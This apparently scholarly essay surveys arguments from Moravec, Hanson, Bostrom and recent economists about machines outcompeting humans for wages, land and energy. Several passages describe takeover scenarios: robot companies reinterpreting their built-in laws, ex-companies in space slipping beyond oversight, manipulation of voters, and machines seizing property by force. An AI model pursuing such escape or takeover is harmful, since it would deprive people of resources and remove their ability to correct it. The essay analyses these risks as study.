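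If nobody can enforce a truce, Moravec's reply is stronger than Krueger's objection, which depends on every company holding back, because a single company that expands would end the truce. Vinge thought the contest might still look unfamiliar, since machines might copy one another's successes much as bacteria trade genetic material with their rivals. Such sharing would not necessarily help people, because an improvement that spreads to every machine raises what all of them can pay for land.

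People might try to escape this competition by becoming machines themselves. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", also in the NASA volume, Moravec imagined copying human minds into a computer network where every mind pays for its memory and processing time. He estimated that a human brain would take up less than 10^15 bits. A simulated body and surroundings might need a thousand times as much, but people do badly without them. In a sensory-deprivation tank, people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours.

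An artificial mind of equal intelligence would not need any of this, so the human would pay perhaps a thousand times the rent to do the same work. Moravec compared such a person to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few might make a living from human-flavoured art. The others would save money by giving up their simulated bodies, then the parts of their minds that served those bodies, and would end up much like the machines they were competing with.

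### Pensions for everyone

Moravec did not expect a completely free market, and *The Age of Robots* proposes several ways to keep people fed. In the first, governments would tax robot companies, since robots would do the work, and pay the money to people as pensions. The United States could do this through its social security system by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Moravec liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a senior automation researcher in the US government, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

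A short calculation shows how heavy the tax would need to be. Suppose people need a fraction h of all the energy, land and materials on the market, and machine industries use the rest. Let f be the fraction of their revenue that those industries spend on resources. If everyone pays the same price, people's share of the resources costs f × h / (1 − h) of industrial revenue. A tax at rate t can therefore pay for it only if

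t ≥ f × h / (1 − h).

If industries spend half their revenue on resources and people need 2 per cent of all resources, a tax of about 1 per cent of revenue is enough. If people need half of all resources, the rate rises to 50 per cent, and the tax and the resource bill together take all the revenue. The rate does not depend on the size of the industry. When machines become more productive and bid up the price of land, tax receipts rise in the same proportion, whereas a pension fixed at £20,000 a year would buy less land.

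The formula works only if governments can collect the tax, and competition makes this harder. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract robot industries with lower taxes, and he thought "tribes" that drove their companies away by taxing too heavily would learn to expect less. But if a company can always move somewhere with slightly lower taxes, the rate could keep falling until it no longer covers the bill. Governments would have to agree on a minimum rate, and each would gain by undercutting it. Taxes on land would hold up better than taxes on companies, because land can't be moved.

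### Votes and built-in laws

People would keep control of the tax laws because only they would vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, and called the vote one of the few advantages people would retain. Voters' main job in the twenty-first century would be to protect their retirement benefits.

Moravec's own account contains a threat to this. Companies would survive by appealing to human customers, so they would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec was describing how companies would win customers, but those customers would also vote, and a company that could sell them anything might also persuade them to vote for lower corporate taxes.

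Much therefore depends on what the companies are built to value. Moravec expected them to have immensely powerful planning systems, with much simpler modules deciding which outcomes counted as good or bad. People could write the law into those modules, something like the whole body of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts. Companies built this way would have no desire to cheat, and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. He saw little wrong with keeping them in bondage, because engineers could build robots to enjoy it. He said in a 1995 *Wired* profile, held in Elon University's collection of predictions, that crafting these laws would be "the thing to do in the 21st century".

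Moravec did expect that companies might interpret their laws creatively, and that people would need a period of tuning to make them follow the intended spirit. Tuning works only while people can recognise a bad interpretation and the company still accepts corrections. Vinge's objection also applies, since a company with fewer scruples would have an advantage. Moravec would have to answer that every company would have the same laws, and that the others would act against any that did not.

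### Companies that police each other

Two more of Moravec's safeguards deal with companies that go wrong anyway. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competing parts. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw by refusing it services or, if necessary, using force. This joint action could protect people from a rogue machine that no human police force could handle.

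Collective policing works if the outlaw company is weaker than all the others combined, and splitting up large companies helps keep it weaker. Antitrust rules therefore help protect people from a single ruler, but they also preserve the competition that drives up the price of land and energy, so people still need the pension.

Moravec thought people could be dangerous too. A person who became an expandable robot would not carry the built-in laws, so companies would have to limit the powers they sold. People could improve their bodies and minds within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up legal standing as a human, including the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, and would receive enough money to set up a home in space.

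### Beyond the reach of voters

Moravec's safeguards depend on companies being near tax collectors, customers, voters and other companies. But he expected companies to move their largest projects into space, because demanding customers on Earth would force them to do enormous amounts of research and Earth would tax big and dangerous facilities heavily. A small "seed" on an asteroid could use local material and sunlight to grow into a facility of almost any size.

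At first these research divisions would answer to parent companies on Earth, but some parents would go bankrupt and leave their divisions with no taxes to pay and no customers to please. The built-in laws of such a division would rarely apply to the situations it met. It would also keep redesigning itself, with no voters to tell it which laws to keep. Moravec called these ex-companies, together with the former humans who had left Earth, "Exes". If an Ex fell behind, its neighbours would probably eat it and use its matter and energy themselves.

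He gave some reasons to expect Exes to behave decently. They would live for a very long time and remember billions of others, as a credit bureau does, so a reputation for honesty would be very valuable. Most would probably keep a core of old principles, because nobody could foresee the consequences of dropping them. But reputation mainly affects how an Ex treats potential trading partners. People on Earth might have little to offer, and a machine could be honest with its business partners while taking the sunlight that people need.

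Moravec also suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. But he expected the frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", so the law-abiding companies would eventually be defending people against larger rivals. For example, if Earth's industries and those in space started at equal size and grew by 3 and 10 per cent a year respectively, the space industries would be about 27 times as large after fifty years.

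Space reduces the overlap between what machines and people need. Moravec told the Ohio panel that dealings with people would become a tiny part of the machines' activity. But space also raises the machines' carrying capacity, which works against people in the two-population model. Moravec gave no figures to show which effect is larger.

### Why he welcomed it

Moravec thought people could see the machines as a "worthy successor" to humanity, or as humanity itself in a new form without its inherited limits, so he did not regard any of this as a tragedy. The title *Mind Children* expresses the same idea. People would enjoy a long and comfortable retirement, and what they had learned and made would go on developing without them.

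He also thought they would enjoy it. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate had spent a few hours finding food and the rest of their time with family and friends, so he believed human nature suited leisure better than office work. His modern examples were Switzerland and the oil states of the Persian Gulf, though he admitted that both relied on foreign workers.

Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist on the Ohio panel, asked whether people wanted to end up where machines had put them out of business. Krueger answered that there was a competition to get there, even if you didn't want to go. That explains why it might happen, but it doesn't answer Stoker's question. Someone who values human culture above all might accept Moravec's succession, if he was right that machines would carry the culture on, but someone who values the people themselves has no reason to accept machines that would outbid them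 for the energy, matter and space they need to live.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin took a similar but more anxious view in a 1991 essay, "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution". They expected that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve into new forms. Animals pass on their genes, but not what they learn or the strength they gain during their lives, so artificial organisms that passed on such improvements directly could evolve much faster. Farmer and Belin thought these organisms might be cold and malevolent or wiser than any human, depending on how well people created them. They wanted people to begin shaping the process while it was still possible.

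### What happened to the marsupials

Moravec supported his forecast in *Robot* with an example from natural history. Ten million years ago, he wrote, the sea separated South America from North America, and marsupials populated the south, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems came south. Within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He concluded that superior robots would do the same to people in a free market.

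Palaeontologists call this meeting of faunas the Great American Biotic Interchange, and its outcome was indeed lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, but only 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestors.

Moravec's timing is badly wrong, though, because the exchange of species took millions of years. Ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon reached South America about 7.3 million years ago, long before the isthmus was complete. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* describes later crossings that came in pulses as sea levels rose and fell.

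His "tigers" were the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials that weighed from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) estimated from fossils how fast sparassodont species appeared and disappeared. About 17 million years ago, species began to disappear faster than new ones appeared, some ten million years before the first northern carnivores arrived. The rates correlated with the diversity of prey, carbon dioxide, sea level and the rise of the Andes, but not significantly with the number of rival predators.

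The best-known case of supposed competition was between two kinds of sabre-tooth, the southern *Thylacosmilus* and the northern cat *Smilodon*. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which each had lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical climates), *Thylacosmilus* scored only 0.1 against *Smilodon populator*, the more widespread cat in South America, and 0.34 against *Smilodon fatalis*. However, *Thylacosmilus* fossils come only from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*. The animals probably never met. The evidence is thin, because the comparison uses only 28 fossil records across the three species, and climate data this coarse could miss local competition.

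The "deer" don't fit the story either. South America's native hoofed mammals had no pouches. *Paleohistology of Caraguatypotherium munozi* notes that proteins from their fossils place them near horses and rhinoceroses, although some studies of their anatomy disagree. Two of them, *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, survived until about 12,000 years ago, some three million years after the land bridge formed. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* lists human hunting, climate change or both as the main suspected causes of their extinction. If hunters were responsible, their extinction would be a better example for Moravec than the one he chose, because a more intelligent newcomer would have caused it.

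Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, attributed the lopsided result to heavy losses among southern mammals, which left fewer to go north. It is still unclear why so many died out, according to TheScienceBreaker's *The puzzling history of South American mammals*. The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin* suggests that northern carnivores moved into territory that other predators had already vacated.

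So what happened to the marsupials in Argentina three million years ago does not support Moravec's claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". But his economic argument, that companies can bid up the price of land, used the marsupials only as an illustration and does not depend on them.

Another biological comparison came up on a mailing list in May 2000, after Moravec wrote that nobody could hope to survive unchanged. The computer scientist Hal Finney pointed out that some species have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, so there might be a niche for people who refused to change. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) replied that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around. His point was that old forms seldom last beside newer ones, so people would be unwise to count on doing so.

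### Joy's proposal to stop

Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Moravec's book after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. The prospect that Moravec welcomed alarmed him. He was also disturbed to find some merit in a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Butler had made much the same point in 1863.

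Joy's own argument was that a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large, well-guarded facilities, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. A small group, or one person, could then start something that nobody could stop. This danger does not require superintelligence or any competition over prices.

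His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up research that was too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Inspectors would have to verify that laboratories complied, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on the forbidden technologies.

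Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, had already told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But a gradual change can still do harm if it is a slow rise in the price of food. Kurzweil made the more serious objection that a broad ban would require something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. Researchers who obeyed the ban would then be unable to develop defences. Kurzweil accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

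In a 2000 reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that Joy had treated technology as if it developed on its own, leaving out the courts, governments and customers who influence what companies build. They pointed to genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until public opposition slowed it. This is a fair criticism of Joy's certainty about the danger, but the example also gives some support to his remedy, since it shows that people can slow a profitable technology when enough of them object.

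Vinge's 1993 argument about bans is harder to answer. The Soviet Union seriously breached even Joy's favourite precedent, the treaty against biological weapons, by running a very large secret programme after signing it in 1972. Biological weapons were also fairly easy to renounce, because they produce nothing that ordinary citizens would miss. But intelligent robots would produce the income from which Moravec wanted to pay everyone's pension, and a government that gave them up would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

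## From 1994: wages and property when workers can be copied

In Moravec's scenario, companies ruin people by bidding up the price of land and energy. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages, rather than prices, if workers could be copied like computer programs.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be extremely hard. Engineers might then learn to scan a human brain and simulate it piece by piece before they understood how it worked, much as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does. Hanson called the simulated person an *upload*. It would have the original's skills and could start work at once, so the supply of trained workers could grow as fast as factories built hardware.

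### A lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its computer and body and be repaid from its earnings.

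The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and a copy needs $5 an hour for hardware, power and loan repayments. At first each copy has $95 an hour left over, so lenders keep funding copies and the lawyer keeps making them. The extra lawyers drive down the fee, and copying stops only when the fee is close to $5. Most uploads might refuse to live like this, but Hanson pointed out that a few willing ones could fill the whole profession. Copies of one woman would make up a large fraction of the new contract lawyers, and many of the old ones would be out of work even though the profession would be larger than ever.

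Wages would first fall to the lowest level that any capable upload accepted. Hanson expected selection to push them lower, since uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short would make the most copies, and investors would look for such people because they were most likely to repay. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because they would keep any rest that made them more productive overall and give up only the "frills".

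The argument depends on copying being cheap and legal, and on there being so many willing uploads that they could not agree to keep wages up. It would also apply to a machine designed from scratch, which could be copied in the same way and might have no minimum standard of living below which it would refuse to work.

### Wages that rise before they fall

Two centuries of new machinery have mostly raised wages, so Hanson needed to explain why the next machines would lower them. He announced a formal model in a message of September 1998. The later version is Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and its main equation is

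Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Y is the economy's output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

Labour is the sum of human work, H, and work by machines that can replace people, U, so L = H + U. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output:

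w = α × Y / L.

While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, U is zero and the wage is α × Y / H, so it rises whenever output per person rises. Cheaper computers help raise output per person, because an accountant with a spreadsheet gets more done. Machines at this stage *complement* human labour, meaning they make it more valuable.

Once machine workers become profitable, investors build them until their earnings only just cover their cost. If P is the price of a computer, i the interest rate and d the rate at which computer prices fall, the wage becomes

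w = P × (i + d).

At this stage machines *substitute* for human labour, so people can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If the price of computers halves every two years, so does the wage. A wage of $32 an hour would fall to $2 after eight years.

Total output meanwhile grows much faster, because the workforce no longer depends on how quickly people have children. If a is the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population, the economy's growth rate before the change is

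(a + α × n + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ),

and afterwards it is

(a + (α + γ) × d) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β and 0.02 for γ, with technology growing by 1 per cent a year, population by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years. Growth then rises from 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles output in 16 years, to 45 per cent, which doubles it in 18 months. Output increases more than thirtyfold in the eight years when the wage falls from $32 to $2.

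In a more realistic version, machines take over one kind of job at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. With rapid growth, machines could still go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in just four years, if people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th.

The fall in wages depends on machines being able to do nearly everything people do, factories and other inputs not getting cheaper as fast as machine labour, and customers not caring who serves them. Hanson also considered a case where customers paid for some services only when a human performed them. If that work kept an exponent of 0.05, human wages would rise with the economy again, and output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

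### Gains from trade without a living wage

The usual reply to forecasts like Hanson's is the principle of comparative advantage. A party has a *comparative advantage* in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than the other party would. Even a person who is worse than a machine at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

Suppose a machine can write 20 pages of contracts or sort 10 crates of fruit in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or sort 5 crates. In the time it takes to sort a crate, the machine could write 2 pages and the person only a fifth of a page, so the person should sort the fruit. Both gain if they trade at one page per crate. The person gets 5 pages for an hour of sorting, when she could have written only one. The machine gets 5 crates for 5 pages, instead of giving up 10 pages to sort them itself.

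Now let there be so many machines that anyone can rent one for $1 an hour. The machine sorts 5 crates in half an hour, which costs $0.50, so no employer will pay the person more than $0.50 for an hour of the same work. In general,

highest wage = rent of a machine-hour × machine-hours needed to replace one human hour.

If she needs $2 for each hour she works to pay for food and shelter, she is $1.50 short, even though she gains from trade as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. Her $0.50 rents half an hour of machine time, which produces 10 pages of contracts, ten times what she could have written herself.

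Barnett (2025) raised the same objection to the principle as Korinek in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. The 2026 essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who receives the gains.

The $2 in the example matters as much as the $0.50, because machines that lower wages may also lower the price of food, unless land or energy makes up most of its cost. The economists who have argued about this since 2024 disagree partly about what a machine-hour will cost and partly about what else will be scarce.

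### How scarce computing power would have to be

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gave the most widely discussed defence of human wages. He begins with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The venture capitalist's time is limited, and Smith argued that computing power, or *compute*, limits AI in much the same way.

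In Smith's example, a block of compute is worth $1,000 if an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, and $2,000 if the AI works as an electrical engineer instead. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but moving it from engineering to medicine would lose $1,000, so the human sees the patient.

That result depends on engineering still being worth $2,000 when more compute becomes available. If compute became so plentiful that the same block rented for $50, patients could buy the AI's much better appointment at that price, and the human doctor might have to charge about $10. Likewise, if the venture capitalist could copy himself for a few dollars a day, his secretary could charge no more for typing than a copy would cost.

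Smith replied that his argument holds even with abundance, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the best uses of compute therefore become more valuable. This is a good reason to think that compute will always have a price. But investors will keep building chips and data centres as long as the rent exceeds the cost, so demand alone can't keep the rent high forever. For the rent to stay high, something has to limit building, and Smith suggested the cost of chip factories, which doubles every four years according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law.

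Recent figures support both sides. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the research institute's reports, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models. The world has more than three billion workers, so the best AI could stay scarce for some time, even though agents can work day and night. But the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

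The falling cost is a problem for Smith even if chips remain expensive, because a machine needs less and less compute to do the same work. If matching an hour of human work costs $100 today and gets cheaper at that rate, it will cost about 60 cents in two years. But Epoch AI's tests covered mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of automating whole jobs may fall more slowly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Adapting a system to a particular bakery or warehouse also costs money, and that cost may not fall as fast as the price of computing.

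### Land, energy and the floor under wages

Smith conceded that his argument might fail if energy were the main limit on AI, since the owners of AI could then outbid other people for energy, as companies do in Moravec's scenario. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said the greater threat was that AI would take the land and energy, rather than all the jobs, and he proposed laws to keep data centres from using too much of either.

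Barnett's article for Epoch AI explains how such a shortage affects wages when there is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. AGI adds to the supply of labour. If factories and roads do not multiply as quickly, each worker has less to work with. In the kind of equation Hanson used, with an exponent of 0.6 for labour, a hundredfold increase in workers with no new capital would cut wages to about 16 per cent of their old level.

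AGI would also build factories, so Barnett considers the case where labour and capital grow together while land stays fixed. Wages then fall much less. If land has an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves wages, and one doubling of productivity cancels the loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages might hold steady or even rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

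For most of history, populations grew until land was scarce and wages fell to subsistence. Starvation then put a floor under wages, because it killed workers and made the survivors' labour more valuable. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor, since machines could go on working at any wage that covered their energy, which might be far less than a person needs for food. He guesses, without deriving the numbers from the model, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Wages would not have to fall if technology kept improving, or if people and machines found more land and energy as fast as the machines multiplied.

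### Tasks that stay human

Smith recommended that his readers look at a more detailed model, Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Output requires every task, so as machines do more of the easy ones, people become more valuable in the hard ones. But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks. Wages rise if capital accumulates fast enough to offset the crowding, and fall otherwise.

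They simulated four cases. When machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising and output grows by about 2 per cent a year. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while growth reaches 18 per cent. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

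Whether wages recover depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines can eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save. A worker then earns the same as a machine that does the same work. In Korinek and Suh's basic model the wage stops falling there, because a machine always costs the same to make, but in Hanson's it keeps falling with the price of computers. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever, but only if no essential resource is fixed in supply. With a fixed resource whose owners receive 10 per cent of income, wages in the slow scenario peak after about ten years, even though machines never take over every task.

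Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after machines can do everything. This resembles Hanson's case of customers who want human service, except that a law could keep people in these jobs even if customers preferred machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts, which need not. He expects machines to do all the bottleneck work as compute becomes abundant, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay human. His explanation is that plenty of people already do this work for so little that replacing them would waste compute. Fortune (2026) reported this as good news of a sort, because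 most people's jobs may not be important enough to automate, but the people who keep those jobs would earn less than a machine would cost.

In Restrepo's model all wages have a ceiling of this kind, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. At the higher estimate for a brain, eight billion brains together perform about 10^28.

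Labor's share of income can shrink toward zero without wages being low. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* says that in the simplest models wages rise once machines can do everything, because people gain from trading with them, though it allows that wages could also fall to zero. Restrepo goes further and proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so the outside economy must be paying people at least as much.

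The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the zone also needs farmland, because its members would have to outbid the machine economy for it. The guarantee also covers only the sum of wages, so a translator could lose everything while a nurse did well. Thompson and colleagues are much less confident that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo's comparison starts from a world with no automation by AI, and that the step from today's partly automated economy to full automation could still leave workers worse off.

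People might feel such differences long before AGI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in 2026, includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. Machines would be substituting for office workers while complementing electricians.

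### What happened to the horses

Working horses are a well-known case of labour that lost its value. Hanson illustrates both stages of his model with horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but a tractor or lorry came to do a horse's daily work for less than the horse cost to keep. Smith blames the cost of city land for stables and of the human time that horses required, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Fodder wasn't the problem, because calories were getting cheaper. A society can therefore grow richer and produce more food while a whole class of workers becomes unable to earn enough to cover its upkeep.

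But horses owned nothing, so when the tractor made a farm more profitable, all of the profit went to the farmer, who also decided whether to breed another foal. People own land and companies, and their spending creates some of the demand for human work. They can also vote for taxes on machines, as Moravec wanted them to.

These differences protect some people far more than others. Somebody with no savings whose government ignores him is in roughly the horse's position once his wage falls below the cost of his food. The horses' history is therefore a fair warning about wages, though a poor guide to what would happen to people with other income.

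### Living on capital

The fruit sorter needs $2 for each hour she works, or $4,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. At $0.50 an hour she earns $1,000. If she also owns $75,000 of investments that return 4 per cent a year after inflation, the returns cover the missing $3,000. With $100,000 she doesn't need to work. Her neighbour, who has the same skills but no savings, cannot survive without help.

This is why Hanson could predict that wages would collapse and still be optimistic. In his growth model, people's incomes can rise rapidly if they keep a constant share of the economy's capital, including machine workers or the debts those workers owe. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about a conversation with Hanson, describes a future in which people live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after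 work*, also expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, though they run a company that aims to automate work and have an interest in saying so.

To keep a constant share of the world's capital, a family has to reinvest some of what its investments earn. If the economy doubles every 18 months and the family spends all those earnings, its income stays the same while its share halves every 18 months. That does no harm as long as food and rent cost what they did before. But if rents rise with the size of the economy, the family will eventually be priced out, as Moravec described. A family that owns its land is therefore safer than one that holds the same value in bonds.

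Hanson advised his readers to prepare by buying shares and property, saving more, and, if possible, selling part of their future wages. Those sales have to happen early, because an investor who expects wages to collapse will pay very little for a share of them. People who own nothing except their ability to work would therefore get the worst price if they waited until the danger was obvious.

To help people who had not prepared, Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, because a tax would leave more wealth to share out. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its earnings.

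Hanson also opposed delay because he thought a later transition would be more sudden and less equal, a reason Joy did not consider. Computers would keep getting cheaper while governments held uploading back, so when it came, copies of the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

### Short people and student loans

Investments have value only while other people, or machines, respect the owner's claim to them. Hanson asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everything else by force. He compared this to children refusing to repay their student loans or to pay for their parents' pensions, and to short people rising up tonight and killing all the tall ones.

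Hanson argued that short people don't kill tall people partly because nobody could be sure where the killing would end. If the tall die tonight, blond people might be next, and many short people are blond. Short people also have tall friends, colleagues and relatives. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend, borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seabed, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. In a footnote he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

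This gives machines a reason to uphold the law, since the rules that protect a pensioner's shares also protect machines' property from one another. But the reason is weaker than the comparison with height suggests, because height varies by degrees, while the line between people and machines may be easy to see. Machines might therefore take from people without making one another feel less safe. Machines designed from scratch might also have no human friends, whereas uploads would at least remember having some.

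Hanson's plan also creates some of the resentment he wanted to avoid. In his favourable case, uploads pay a large part of their earnings to human lenders, who could stop working and grow steadily richer while billions of copies got by on very little. This division looks more like the sharply separated classes he said tend to rebel than like the difference between short and tall people.

The threat could also come from other people. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and stop paying workers even the value of what they produce. Barnett is optimistic about human welfare overall but does not rule out that people will lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Smith thinks it unlikely that a few owners with robot armies would overthrow governments and let everyone else starve. But a market can worsen a famine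 without an overthrow or any violation of property rights. Smith himself gives the example of India in the late nineteenth century, where land went to cash crops for distant buyers, which is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

People would also have less bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in his AGI economy nobody would miss them. Workers have often won and defended legal rights by threatening to strike, but shareholders living on the income of automated companies would have no work to withhold.

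## 2004 to 2014: one dominant machine or many competing ones

Hanson's copied lawyers earn very little, but each copy still thinks her life is worth living. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that such competition, if it continued, could eliminate everyone capable of enjoying anything. He argued that only a single world authority could reliably prevent this, though that authority might itself be terrible. Over the next decade, writers on superintelligence debated whether one machine would dominate or many would compete.

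### What competition might leave behind

Bostrom described two ways in which the things people value could disappear. In the first, uploads replace their own mental skills with rented ones. An upload who does her accounts once a month can hire a specialised module and give up her own arithmetic. She might then hire other modules to put her thoughts into words and make her plans. Each step saves money, but in the end there may be only modules trading with one another, perhaps none of them conscious.

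In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop having fun. People spend much of their time on jokes, music, dancing and sport, and evolution may have favoured some of these as ways to show off to possible mates and allies. Digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort by letting others test them. The most successful might then do only dull, repetitive work.

Suppose one group of agents reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a little on music and grows by 9 per cent. If they start out equal, the music lovers have only about 1 per cent of the total wealth after 500 years. Bostrom noted that a group can be "outcompeted" in two senses. While both groups have room to grow, the music lovers' share of the wealth shrinks, but they may be richer than ever. Once land or energy runs out, their wealth shrinks along with their share, and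 they begin to disappear.

### The case for a singleton, and its price

A government could protect the music lovers with a tax that slowed the other group by one percentage point. But if a neighbouring country has no such tax, its economy grows faster, and the same competition continues between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton* could control evolution in the long run, meaning a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine. Moravec's law-abiding companies, acting together against outlaws, would nearly form a singleton until something in space outgrew them.

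Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would replace a gradual loss that nobody chooses with the risk of a permanent one that a single agency could impose. People under a bad government today can sometimes emigrate, and rival governments may put pressure on it or outlast it. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to go. The power that lets it stop harmful competition would also let it stop anyone from removing it, so a mistake about what people value could last as long as civilisation does.

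### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a single machine could start competing for resources just by reasoning about its goal, without the many generations that selection takes to change how agents behave. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Later authors usually call them *instrumental goals*, things an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal.

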